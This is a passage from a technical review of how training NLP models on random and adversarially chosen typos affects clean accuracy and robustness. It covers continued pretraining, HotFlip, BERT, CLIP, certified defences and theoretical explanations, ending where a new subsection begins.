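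Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, train language models with 7 billion parameters using a matching loss in which neither side is frozen. The loss pulls the predictions for a noisy prompt towards those for its clean version and pushes them away from those for an unrelated prompt. It does not directly reward the right answer or hold the clean predictions in place, so clean accuracy needs particularly careful checking.

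### Keeping the original model's predictions

The most complete method of this kind is for language models that generate text one token at a time. In *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts* (2025), Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa applied it to five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They continued pretraining on web pages for only 1,000 steps, about 64 million tokens, and trained small low-rank updates to the weights.

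Half of the documents stayed clean. For each of the others, a program randomly chose a noise rate between 0 and 100% and edited that share of the words, making one random character insertion, deletion, replacement or swap in each. On average, about a quarter of all words were edited.

Ordinary pretraining on such text would teach a model to write typos, because its task is to predict whatever comes next. Kojima and colleagues therefore use this loss:

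$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\in J}\;\sum_{v\in V} P_{\text{original}}(v\mid \text{clean text before } j)\,\log P_{\theta}(v\mid \text{noisy text before } j)$$

Here *J* is the set of token positions in unedited words, *N* is the number of those positions, and *V* is the vocabulary. Suppose the training text contains "The capital of Frnace is Paris".

- The model in training reads the noisy text, including "Frnace". This is the part that teaches it to cope with typos.
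- The sum skips the tokens of "Frnace", so the model never learns to produce the misspelling.
- At "Paris", the target is the full set of probabilities that the original, frozen model gives after reading "France". If that model gives "Paris" 80% and spreads the rest over other words, the new model should do the same. Ordinary training would push "Paris" towards 100%. Copying the original probabilities protects what the model already knows.

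In the clean documents, both models read the same text. At the start of training they are also identical, so their predictions match and the clean half has no effect on the weights. It pulls the predictions on clean text back only after learning from noisy text has changed them.

Kojima and colleagues tested the models with four worked examples in the prompt and no further training. The noisy test text had edits in about half of its words. The table gives each original model's accuracy, with the change after training in brackets:

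| Model | Film reviews, clean | Film reviews, noisy | News topics, clean | News topics, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) | 62.4 (+2.1) | 50.7 (+4.4) | 66.4 (+0.8) | 47.5 (+5.8) |
| Gemma2 (2 billion) | 93.0 (0.0) | 88.9 (+1.9) | 71.1 (−0.5) | 64.4 (+2.5) |
| Pythia (2.8 billion) | 88.1 (+1.9) | 77.1 (+4.6) | 72.2 (+0.8) | 73.4 (+2.5) |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 95.2 (−0.3) | 90.8 (+2.8) | 86.2 (+0.5) | 84.3 (+2.3) |
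| Llama3 (8 billion) | 94.6 (0.0) | 90.9 (+2.1) | 83.3 (+0.5) | 78.5 (+3.6) |

With real typing errors in place of random edits, accuracy rose in 17 of 20 comparisons across four classification tasks.

The tests have only 872 and 1,000 items, too few to rule out a one-point loss in any single case. But there are also results for the models on six general English tests, such as science questions and sentence completion. Of those 30 clean scores, 15 fell, 11 rose and 4 stayed the same, with an average change of −0.03 points and no fall larger than 0.8. The average for Mistral and Llama3 was −0.2, so larger models may lose a little accuracy. The largest falls were on a Spanish test of whether two sentences mean the same, where Gemma2, Mistral and Llama3 lost 1.7 to 2.1 points and the other two models gained about one. All the training text was English, so developers who need other languages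 have reason to test them separately.

Kojima and colleagues then removed parts of the method. These are the results for Llama3 on news topics:

| Training | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 78.5 |
| Ordinary prediction, clean text | 68.9 | 73.9 |
| Ordinary prediction, noisy text | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary prediction, noisy text, skipping edited words | 63.3 | 41.1 |
| Full method | 83.8 | 82.1 |

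Ordinary prediction on noisy text loses 79 points. Skipping the edited words recovers 59 of them, and copying the original probabilities recovers the remaining 20. The three methods ranked in the same order with GPT2-XL on clean text, but the differences were smaller.

However, ordinary training on clean text also lowered clean accuracy by 14 points, so noise can't be the only cause. Kojima and colleagues suspect that their small batches made training unstable. The 4.3% accuracy also suggests a broken model, since guessing among the four topics would give 25%. The full method is much more stable under these settings, but a lower learning rate or larger batches might have made ordinary prediction much less harmful. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much clean accuracy the special loss would save in a well-tuned run.

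The method requires a second pass through the original model at every step. Low-rank updates save memory because switching them off restores the original model. A developer training a classifier could adapt the idea by training on clean text, freezing a copy, and then penalising differences from the copy's predictions on clean text while also training on the correct labels. Without the labels, the loss would also preserve the frozen copy's mistakes.

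## Training on adversarially chosen character edits

Most of the experiments so far trained models on random typos, which resemble slips of the finger, but some people misspell words on purpose. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, give the example of spammers, who alter words to get past filters and can keep trying until one spelling works. Adversarial training prepares a model for this by searching for damaging edits during training. Its measured effect on clean accuracy ranges from a small gain to a loss of more than 20 points. The largest losses came from training that allowed edits to turn one real word into another, and some of the smallest losses came from training that gave almost no protection.

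### How a gradient picks a letter

A character model reads each letter as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place that stands for that letter. Replacing the letter *a* with *b* changes the 1 for *a* to a 0 and the 0 for *b* to a 1. The gradient gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each number, so the estimated effect of the flip is the gradient for the new letter minus the gradient for the old one:

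$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

Here $x_i^{(b)}$ is the number that stands for letter *b* at position *i* of the text.

One of the examples in *HotFlip* is a news item about a South African township celebrating its centenary "in a mood of optimism". The classifier gives the label "World" a probability of 57%. With invented gradients, four possible flips in "mood" might compare like this:

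| Flip | Gradient, new letter | Gradient, old letter | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| mood → food | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| mood → moid | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| mood → mooP | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.3 |
| mood → moon | 1.1 | −0.4 | 1.5 |

"Moon" has the highest estimate, but the method rules out flips that produce a word in the vocabulary, because these are more likely to change the meaning. That leaves "mooP", the flip in the published example. After this flip, the classifier labelled the item as science and technology with 95% confidence. The probability of "World" fell from 57% to at most 5%, so the loss (minus the natural logarithm of that probability) rose from 0.56 to at least 3.0.

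The gradient's advantage is speed. With an alphabet of 70 symbols, a 200-character text has 13,800 possible flips, and an exact search would run the model on each one. The gradient ranks them all after one forward and one backward pass.

The ranking is only approximate, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and a flip is a large one. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) flipped one letter in every word of their German test sentences and compared the estimated rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, though part of it may reflect sentence length, since longer sentences have more flips and more words to mistranslate. The estimates still make an attacker much more efficient. To remove a particular word from a French sentence's translation, an attacker using gradients changed 1.9 characters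 on average, compared with 7.7 for one making random edits.

### A small gain on news topics

Training with these flips repeats four steps:

1. Run the model on a batch of clean texts and compute the gradient for every character.
2. In each text, apply the highest-ranked flips, all at once, up to the edit budget.
3. Add the edited texts to the batch with their original labels, and update the model on the whole batch.
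4. Move on to the next batch and compute new gradients with the updated model, so that the edits follow its current weaknesses.

*HotFlip* applied adversarial training to a character-based classifier that sorts AG-News items into four topics. The training attack flipped 20% of the characters in each text. It used no insertions or deletions, which shift all the later letters in a word and take longer to compute. A comparison model trained on texts with random character changes instead. For both models, the altered texts were added to batches of clean text.

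| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random edits | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Chosen edits | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on chosen edits lowered the clean error by 0.62 points, a gain of 47 items out of 7,600. If the two error rates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.44 points, and the 95% interval would run from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.5. The gain would be significant in a paired test if the models differed on fewer than about 575 items. For that, they would have to share roughly half of their errors, which two networks of the same design could easily do. But a paired test doesn't account for variation between training runs, and each error rate apparently comes from a single run.

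The way the edit budget was chosen is another reason for doubt. The researchers settled on 20% by comparing accuracy on a development set, so the chosen-edit model was the best of several runs, while the baseline may have had only one. The development and test items are separate, so the model wasn't selected for lucky answers on the test. But the selection does favour training runs that happen to go well, and those tend to do better on both sets.

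The comparison with random edits is slightly stronger evidence. The chosen-edit model's error rate on clean text was 0.95 points lower than the random-edit model's, a difference of about 2.1 standard errors even without pairing. Both models' training data also kept the clean text. However, the comparison covers only two runs, and the researchers may have tuned the budget only for chosen edits.

The gain in robustness is much too large to be due to chance. If the success rates count only items that the model first classified correctly, accuracy under attack rose from about 2% to 28%. Accuracy stayed low partly because the test attack was stronger than the training attack. The test attack used a beam search that added edits one at a time and kept the ten most promising combinations, while the training attack made all its flips after computing the gradient once.

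### Translation, with and without clean text

Ebrahimi and colleagues extended the method to insertions, deletions and swaps, and trained translation models on the TED talks that Belinkov and Bisk had used. They made one edit in every word, choosing the most damaging one by gradient, and kept the four types of edit in the proportions found in real misspellings. This took about three times as long as normal training. They also trained a model on random edits of the same four types, and one on a mixture in which half of the noisy examples had chosen edits and the other half had shuffled words or real misspellings. The scores are in BLEU:

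| Training | French, clean | German, clean | Czech, clean | French, random edits | French, chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 37.54 | 31.81 | 26.44 | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 28.27 | 22.31 | 32.62 | 13.60 |
| Chosen edits | 37.15 | 31.81 | 25.53 | 32.72 | 31.94 |
| Mixture | 37.81 | 31.54 | 25.45 | 32.00 | 30.01 |

Training on random edits lowered clean BLEU by 3.1 to 4.1 points, while training on edits chosen by gradient lowered it by at most 0.9 points, and not at all in German. The model trained on chosen edits also did as well on random edits as the model trained on random ones. Choosing the edits by gradient seems to nearly eliminate the loss in clean accuracy.

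A simpler explanation is that only the chosen-edit model was trained on clean text. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that they had to train on both clean and edited sentences to score well on clean text. They describe the random-edit model only as similar to the approach of Belinkov and Bisk, who replaced the whole training set with a noisy copy, so it probably saw no clean sentences. Its drops in score on clean text fit this explanation. They are similar to those of Belinkov and Bisk's models trained on keyboard typos, and much larger than those of the models trained by Karpukhin and colleagues, who left most words clean.

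The chosen-edit model also received new edits in every epoch, while the random-edit model may have trained on a single fixed copy. A fair comparison would train both models on the same clean sentences, with new edits in every epoch. Without that comparison, these results are weak evidence that chosen edits reduce clean accuracy less than random ones.

The gap in the last column is probably too wide as well. Each attack started from the kind of text the model had trained on, so the random-edit model was attacked on sentences that already had random edits, while the chosen-edit model was attacked on clean ones. Real misspellings allow a more even comparison because neither model had trained on them. On French text with such misspellings, the normal model scored 19.2, the random-edit model 21.6 and the chosen-edit model 23.7.

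The mixture again shows that the effect of noise on clean accuracy depends heavily on what else is in the training data. In this study, a French model trained only on real misspellings lost 11.2 BLEU on clean text. The mixture also contained real misspellings, but models trained on it scored 0.3 BLEU above the baseline on clean text in French, 0.3 below in German and 1.0 below in Czech. The French and German differences are too small to interpret, given about 1,100 test sentences per language and apparently one run per model.

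### BERT and the cost of weak training

Using gradients to choose which letter to flip doesn't work directly for BERT, because an edit can split a word like "nature" from one token into three instead of swapping one token for another. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) give this reason in *Robust Encodings* for not using gradient-based adversarial training as a baseline. The alternative is to try many edits and measure the loss after each. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) combines the two approaches. It computes the gradient on the clean text, applies one randomly chosen type of edit at every position, and selects a variant to train on. Its edits include doubled letters and Cyrillic characters that look like Latin ones.

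Three studies trained BERT on film reviews from the same collection and tested it on clean and attacked text. Each arrow runs from normal training to training with edits:

| Study | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | The attacker may edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues | Random edits | 90.3 → 90.2 | 45.8 → 41.0 | One letter per review |
| Pruthi and colleagues | Adversarial | 90.3 → 89.6 | 45.8 → 47.0 | One letter per review |
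| Jones and colleagues | Random edits | 93.8 → 92.2 | 8.7 → 17.1 | One letter per word |
| *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* | Adversarial | 92.4 → 87.2 | 33 → 69 | One character per review |

Pruthi and colleagues started from a fully trained BERT. They repeatedly added misspelled reviews that the current model got wrong and trained it further, until accuracy under attack stopped improving on development data. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, but the training gave hardly any protection. When the attacker could edit two letters, the adversarially trained model was 20.2% accurate, compared with 24.6% for the original.

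The models reportedly learned the training examples well but failed when the attacker misspelled other words. Each altered review had only one edit, and an attacker can choose from thousands. A model can memorise that a particular misspelling of "beautiful" indicates a positive review without learning anything about misspellings of "dreadful". If such training reduces clean accuracy only slightly, that is little evidence of how much effective training would reduce it.

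A larger cost doesn't guarantee more protection either. Jones and colleagues added four randomly misspelled copies of every training example, on six tasks:

| Task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 93.8 → 92.2 | 8.7 → 17.1 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 87.7 → 84.3 | 10.0 → 1.0 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 91.3 → 88.7 | 17.4 → 27.6 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 84.6 → 83.0 | 0.7 → 15.4 |
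| Questions and answers (QNLI) | 88.6 → 87.4 | 0.7 → 10.7 |
| Inference, small dataset (RTE) | 71.1 → 63.5 | 1.8 → 1.4 |

Clean accuracy fell on all six tasks, from an average of 86.2% to 83.1%, and average accuracy under attack rose only from 6.6% to 12.2%. MRPC and RTE, which have by far the least training data, lost the most clean accuracy and gained no protection. The RTE drop is uncertain because it amounts to 21 items in a test set of only 277. Training used five versions of every example, so too much repetition may also have contributed to the loss of clean accuracy, as it probably did in Srivastava and Chiang's experiment on Romanian news.

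Of these, only the adversarial training in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* gave strong protection. Its attack, Charmer, puts a space at each position in turn to find the 20 positions where a change raises the loss most. It then tries every character at those positions and keeps the edit that raises the loss most. The training loss combines the error against the correct labels on clean text with a penalty for predicting something different on the attacked version.

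When the attacker was limited to one edit, the attack success rate fell from 64% to 20%. Given the clean accuracies, this means accuracy under attack rose from about 33% to 69%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.2%, which is about 70% more errors on clean reviews, though the paper describes the effect as minimal.

Some of the drop in clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.2% may not be due to the edits. The baseline appears to be a publicly available BERT model, not one trained with the same settings as the adversarial models. A baseline trained for one epoch with those settings might have scored lower. The adversarial models' clean accuracy was still rising during their single epoch of training, so longer training might have raised it further. Random seeds alone don't explain the drop, since the five runs had a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

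Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how many inputs come from attackers. A model that loses 5.2 points on clean text and gains 36 under attack is more accurate overall if more than about one input in eight comes from an attacker. A spam filter may well receive that many, but a tool that sorts customer feedback probably won't. For Pruthi and colleagues' adversarial training, the same calculation gives more than one in three.

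### When the worst edit is another word

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, report a much better trade for CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into vectors so that matching pairs lie close together. They retrained only the part that reads text, on 80,000 captions. Their loss compares the vector for an attacked caption with the one that the original model, kept frozen, gives for the clean caption:

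$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x':\;d(x,x')\le 1} \big\| f_{\text{original}}(x) - f_\theta(x') \big\|^2\Big]$$

This resembles the method of Kojima and colleagues, who also used a frozen copy of the model as the target. Without edits, the two vectors would be identical at the start, so the loss would be zero and training would change nothing. The same training on clean captions would therefore produce the untouched model, and comparing against it isolates the effect of the edits.

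To find a damaging edit quickly, a program tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the most damaging position, and then tries 50 random characters there. For a small version of CLIP, this search took about 3 seconds per batch of 128 captions and gave nearly the same robustness as Charmer, which took 118 seconds.

They tested the model on AG-News by matching each text to pictures that represent the four topics. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, CLIP matches each picture to captions such as "a photo of a bear". Only the text side of the model changed in these results:

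| Model | News, clean | News, one chosen edit | ImageNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 74.4 → 73.9 | 44.7 → 60.1 | 76.4 → 73.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | 71.1 → 71.1 | 37.6 → 50.2 | 77.2 → 77.0 |
| ViT-g/14 | 67.3 → 67.3 | 35.8 → 47.4 | 77.8 → 76.3 |

On news topics, the robust text encoders gained 12 to 15 points of accuracy under attack and lost at most half a point on clean text. On ImageNet, also with clean captions, accuracy fell by up to 3 points, so testing only on news would have missed most of the loss.

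Training on these edits probably lowers clean accuracy because the most damaging one-letter edit often turns a word into another real word. In one of the researchers' examples, a caption about a "grizzly bear" became one about a "grizzly beer". Training on that edit pulls the vector for "beer" towards the vector for "bear", although the two should stay apart. To prevent this, the researchers allowed only edits that reduced the number of English words in the caption.

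Abad Rocamora and colleagues varied both this rule and the number of candidates the search tried. The results are for the ViT-L/14 model with an image encoder that was already robust, and one candidate means a random edit:

| Candidates tried | Real words allowed? | News, clean | News, one chosen edit | ImageNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text training | – | 78.7 | 44.5 | 74.7 |
| 1 | No | 78.2 | 54.4 | 74.7 |
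| 10 | No | 78.3 | 59.9 | 74.8 |
| 50 | No | 78.0 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| 1 | Yes | 78.7 | 57.6 | 74.7 |
| 10 | Yes | 78.6 | 64.8 | 70.1 |
| 50 | Yes | 78.2 | 66.3 | 65.5 |

Without the rule, ImageNet accuracy fell by 9.2 points with a thorough search and by 21.4 with two edits per caption. Clean news accuracy stayed within a point of the original throughout. A model needs to tell "bear" from "beer" to recognise a thousand kinds of object, but not to sort news into four topics. The average distance between the vectors for ten ImageNet class names also shrank as the search became more thorough and the number of edits grew.

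Random edits did not lower ImageNet accuracy with or without the rule, presumably because a random change rarely produces a real word. They also provided much of the protection. Without the rule, random edits raised accuracy under attack by 13 points, while the most thorough search raised it by 22. With the rule, the gain from random edits was only 10 points, perhaps because the program leaves the caption unedited whenever an edit breaks the rule.

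For someone training a similar model, this suggests starting with random edits and then searching over about ten candidates, excluding real words. In this experiment, that raised robustness by 15 points without lowering ImageNet accuracy. Each row is apparently from a single run, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

Results on other tasks are less favourable. When both the text and image encoders were made robust, the two larger models lost 0.8 to 4.3 points on three collections of reviews, while the smallest gained on two and was almost unchanged on the third. Some of these changes may come from the image encoder, because the classifier compares each review with pictures.

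### Guarantees against every edit

Because a search can miss damaging edits, certified training aims for a proof that no edit within the budget can change the answer. In separate work on this, Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate an upper limit *G* on how far a single edit can move the gap between the scores of the top two labels. The number of edits that the model can provably withstand is then at least

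$$\left\lfloor \frac{\text{score of the top label} - \text{score of the next}}{G} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the gap is 2.6 and *G* is 1, no two edits can change the label. With normal training, their film-review classifiers had values of *G* between 129 and 2,850, so they could not certify a single review. The true effect of one edit may be far smaller than *G*, but the proof has to use the limit.

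Forcing *G* down to 1 produced the drop of 20 points or more in clean accuracy described at the start. They also tried a gentler approach, adding a penalty on *G* to the loss. These are the results for one of the three ways they measured distances between vectors:

| Training | *G* | Clean accuracy | Provably correct after any one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 129.1 | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Penalty of 0.001 | 37.7 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
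| Penalty of 0.01 | 8.8 | 81.6% | 0.1% |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 0.1 | 57.5% | 34.1% |
| *G* fixed at 1 | 1.0 | 66.6% | 7.2% |

Always guessing the more common label would score 55.7%, so the model with the strongest penalty had learned almost nothing. No setting gave both useful accuracy and useful guarantees.

The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the task. On a collection of fake and genuine news articles, the certified classifiers had a clean accuracy of 98 to 100%, so the training can't have lowered it by more than 2 points. They were also provably correct after any one edit on 85 to 91% of the articles. That test used only 50 articles, but the result is plausible because one character matters less in a long text. Even within AG-News, the items they could certify were longer on average than the others.

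Jones and colleagues instead obtain guarantees by simplifying the text before it reaches BERT. They group words that could produce the same typo and replace every word with the most common member of its group. They assign a misspelled word to the group of the most common word it could have come from. Most typos then leave BERT's input unchanged, and a program can check the few different inputs that typos can still produce.

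This lowered average clean accuracy over the six tasks from 86.2% to 76.1%, but 71.3% of the answers were provably correct even if an attacker edited every word. On film reviews, clean accuracy was 83.1% and provable accuracy was 80.7%. Another group's earlier certified training guaranteed 74.9% accuracy against up to three character substitutions, using a network with clean accuracy below 80.7%.

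The loss comes from merging words that BERT would otherwise distinguish. Larger groups cancel out more typos but also erase more differences in meaning. When Jones and colleagues put all words connected by a chain of shared typos into one group, average clean accuracy fell further, to 72.7%, and guaranteed accuracy was also slightly lower, at 70.0%.

Another defence is to correct the spelling first. Pruthi and colleagues placed a word-recognition model in front of BERT, which raised accuracy under a one-letter attack from 45.8% to 75.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 90.3% to 88.3%. This is a much better trade-off than their adversarial training achieved, although it doesn't guarantee robustness.

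Both defences assume that the attacker does not change a word's first or last letter and uses only lower-case English letters. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* tested them with up to ten edits per film review. Under rules like these, the attack succeeded on 70% of reviews against the word-recognition model and on 1% against a version of the word-group defence. Removing only the restriction to lower-case letters raised those rates to 99% and 98%.

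## Why clean accuracy falls or rises, and how to find the cause

In principle, a model can learn to handle typos without losing any accuracy on clean text. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, prove this for the case where no edit changes the most likely label. Let *f*\* be the classifier with the lowest possible error on clean text. Under that assumption it gives the same answer to a text and to every edited version, so an attacker gains nothing. Any other classifier *f* does at least as badly under attack as on clean text, because the attacker can leave the text alone. So:

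$$\text{error}_{\text{attack}}(f)\;\ge\;\text{error}_{\text{clean}}(f)\;\ge\;\text{error}_{\text{clean}}(f^*)\;=\;\text{error}_{\text{attack}}(f^*)$$

The same classifier is therefore the best one on both clean and attacked text. A similar argument works for random edits.

Robustness to edits conflicts with clean accuracy only when an edited text is identical to a clean text with a different right answer. In an example from Jones and colleagues, "aet" could be a misspelling of "at" or of "abet". No model can always tell which, but "aet" is not a clean word, so mistakes on it need not affect accuracy on "at" or "abet".

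The argument also assumes that the model can represent *f*\* and gets enough data and training steps to find it. If noise training lowers clean accuracy, at least one of these assumptions has failed.

### When the typo is another word

Suppose that "from" occurs 4 times per 1,000 words and "form" 0.2 times (round figures, for illustration). A program turns some share of the "from" tokens into "form", and alters the same share of the "form" tokens. The training text then contains, per 1,000 words:

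| Share altered | Genuine "form" | "Form" that should be "from" | Share of "form" tokens that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.198 | 0.04 | 17% |
| 3% | 0.194 | 0.12 | 38% |
| 5% | 0.190 | 0.20 | 51% |
| 10% | 0.180 | 0.40 | 69% |

Above about 4.8% noise, a model given only the word "form" does best on the training text by reading it as "from", so it gets every "form" in clean text wrong. It makes few errors on the more common word. At 10% noise, it gets fewer than 1% of "from" tokens wrong. Jones and colleagues describe the same asymmetry for words that share a code in their defence, where the model treats the code like the frequent word at the expense of the rare one.

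Rates like these can occur in practice. Karpukhin and colleagues' recipe swaps letters in 10% of words and never moves the first or last letter, so in English the only possible swap in "from" produces "form".

Context prevents most of the damage. Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990) built a spelling corrector that ranks each candidate by the word's frequency times the typo's probability, and context adds a third factor. At the 10% rate, the odds are 2.2 to 1 that a "form" should be "from". If the words "fill in the" are 1,000 times more likely before "form" than before "from", the odds become about 450 to 1 that "form" is correct. Collisions should therefore do the most harm in short texts, such as the search query "tax form france", where both words make sense.

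If some sentences are left entirely clean, the model could also use the rest of a sentence to judge whether a word is a typo. Editing 10% of words everywhere produces about as many typos as editing 20% of words in half of the sentences. If a quarter of the edits swap inner letters, about 36% of all "form" tokens are typos for "from" under both recipes. In a twenty-word sentence with no other typos, the chance that "form" is a typo is still 36% under the first recipe, because the edits are independent. Under the second it is only about 1%, because a noised sentence would almost always contain other typos. No experiment seems to have tested whether models use this clue, but it is a reason to leave whole sentences clean rather than spread the edits across all of them.

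The best measured evidence that collisions matter comes from the CLIP experiment with "bear" and "beer", where banning edits that produce real words prevented most of the drop in ImageNet accuracy. But random edits did no measurable harm in that experiment.

Banning edits that produce real words also has a drawback, because people make such errors. Pedler and Mitton (2010), in *A Large List of Confusion Sets for Spellchecking*, cite an estimate that a quarter to a third of all spelling errors are real words. In texts by dyslexic writers, they found "form" for "from" about 20 times, more often than any other pair except "there" for "their". Their list gives likely confusions for nearly 6,000 words, and a developer could use it to block only edits that turn a common word into a much rarer one.

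### Too little data or too little training

If a program edits 20% of the words, each correct spelling appears 20% less often in the training data. That hardly matters for a word that occurs a thousand times, but a name that occurs once has a 20% chance of appearing only misspelled in a fixed noisy copy. The correct spellings of many common words were missing in this way when Belinkov and Bisk trained on real misspellings. If the program makes new edits in each of ten epochs, the chance that the name is never spelled correctly falls to about one in ten million.

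Heigold and colleagues point out that noise also makes the data sparser. Replacing one letter in a six-letter word can produce 150 different misspellings, and other kinds of edit add more. If the word appears 50 times in the training data and 20% of those occurrences are misspelled, the model is trained on about ten misspellings.

After the same number of steps, a noise-trained model may be less fully trained than the baseline, because averaging over many noisy variants takes longer. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, note that training with noisy input requires many more presentations of the examples. They studied small networks and numerical noise, but the point probably holds for typos.

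Even correctly labeled noisy examples can make a model less accurate on clean text. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proves this for linear regression, and its smallest example can be adapted to text. Suppose a model scores reviews by adding up one weight per word piece, and it receives a misspelled "dreadful" as "dread" and "fil". The correct weights are −1 for "dread" and 0 for "fil", but neither piece occurs in the clean training data.

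- Normal training leaves both weights at 0.
- Noise training adds the misspelled word with its correct score of −1. Many pairs of weights fit this score. A method that prefers small weights gives each piece −0.5.

The weight for "dread" has improved, but the weight for "fil" has got worse. If the two pieces never occur together in clean text, the squared error on clean text rises whenever "fil" is more than three times as common as "dread". A few clean examples containing "fil" would fix its weight at 0 and remove the added error, so this kind of error should shrink as the training set grows.

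Robust self-training avoids the expense of more labelled examples by having the normally trained model label extra clean text. A new model then trains on that text with noise added. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression this method never does worse on clean data than normal training. The method resembles Kojima and colleagues' loss, which keeps the new model's predictions close to those of the normally trained model.

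### Small models and heavy edits

A model with too little capacity can't fit both the clean and noisy versions of its training examples, so its accuracy falls even on those examples. Heigold and colleagues doubt that this is the usual obstacle, because a large enough neural network can represent practically any function. They think the difficulty lies in training. The BERT models with extra layers and the collapse of meanChar are both consistent with this view. Underfitting is clearest in certified training, which deliberately restricts what the model can compute.

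Heavy edits can also destroy the evidence for the label. If a program replaces 30% of the characters, a three-letter word such as "not" stays intact only about a third of the time. A reader of "I would nqx see it again" can't tell whether the review is good or bad. The best prediction for such a text is the overall share of positive reviews. A model with unlimited capacity would learn to be less confident only on garbled text, but a real model may also become less confident about clean sentences that resemble the garbled ones.

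Lower confidence in the right answer should raise the loss before it reduces accuracy. If the probability of the right answer drops from 95% to 70%, the model still answers correctly, but the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.36.

Names are particularly vulnerable to character noise, and Heigold and colleagues' sample translations show how hard they are to translate from noisy text. One substitution turns "Iran" into "Iraq", and most sentences about one country would read naturally with the other. If the reference translation still has "Iran", training on the pair teaches the model to translate "Iraq" as "Iran". Random edits rarely make this change, but an adversarial search might well find it.

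### Why noise can raise clean accuracy

Noise can also make it harder for a model to memorise its training examples, which helps if the model would otherwise overfit. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what small numerical noise does to the loss. Take a network with output *y*(*x*), a target *t* and the squared error ½(*y* − *t*)². Add to each input number a small random amount ξ with mean zero and variance η², independent of the others. A Taylor expansion gives the output on the noisy input:

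$$y(x+\xi)\approx y(x)+\sum_i \xi_i\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}+\frac12\sum_{i,j}\xi_i\xi_j\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}$$

Putting this into the squared error and averaging over the noise removes every term with a single ξ, because the noise has mean zero. To order η², this leaves

$$\frac12(y-t)^2+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2+(y-t)\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i^2}\right]$$

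With plenty of data, the best network's output is close to the average target for each input, so *y* − *t* averages to nearly zero and the last term drops out. This leaves the ordinary error plus a penalty on the squared slopes, which measure how strongly the output reacts to each input. For a linear model *y* = *wx*, the penalty is ½η²*w*², the familiar penalty on large weights.

Karpukhin and colleagues cite this result as a forerunner of their method, but it applies only loosely to typos. Changing a letter is not a small step for either a character model or a subword model. Typos also don't have mean zero, because they always move the input away from the correct spelling and systematically replace common pieces with rare ones. The result probably still holds qualitatively, in that training on typos discourages a model from relying too heavily on any single letter or word.

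Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models*, derived a result for text itself, although they replaced whole words. In their simplest scheme, a program replaces each word of the context with probability γ by a random word, drawn according to how often words occur in the training text. For a model that predicts each word from the one before, the average effect is

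$$p_\gamma(\text{next}\mid\text{previous})=(1-\gamma)\,p(\text{next}\mid\text{previous})+\gamma\,p(\text{next})$$

Suppose "purple" never follows "Humpty" in the training text but makes up one word in 10,000 overall. Without noise, the estimated probability of "Humpty purple" is zero. With noise at γ = 0.1, it is one in 100,000. Language modellers call this smoothing, and had long used it to avoid ruling out word pairs just because they were missing from a small sample. But *Induced Model Matching* (2024) shows that noising only the context is equivalent to smoothing only in some cases, such as this one, where γ is constant and replacement words are drawn by frequency.

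On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the simple scheme lowered a large model's perplexity on clean text from 77.5 to 76.1. A refined scheme, which also noised the word to be predicted and adapted the noise rate to the context, lowered it to 73.4. Xie and colleagues then compared models with almost the same overall perplexity. On word pairs absent from the training text, the model trained with simple noise had a perplexity of 2,612, compared with 2,881 for the model trained without noise. So the noise helped where the data were sparse, as expected if it acts as smoothing.

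For English-to-German translation, the refined scheme raised BLEU from 24.6 to 26.0. But noising only the English source, where a developer would put typos, raised it by just 0.2, and noising only the German raised it by 1.0. These results give little reason to expect large clean-text gains from adding typos to the input.

Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) constructed a regression task with a simple correct function and noisy labels, and robust training beat normal training at every sample size. The advantage disappeared when the labels had no noise. This suggests that training on typos would help clean accuracy most on small, carelessly labelled datasets with little other regularisation.

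### Finding the cause

Three measurements narrow down the cause of a fall in clean accuracy. All of them need a baseline trained without noise.

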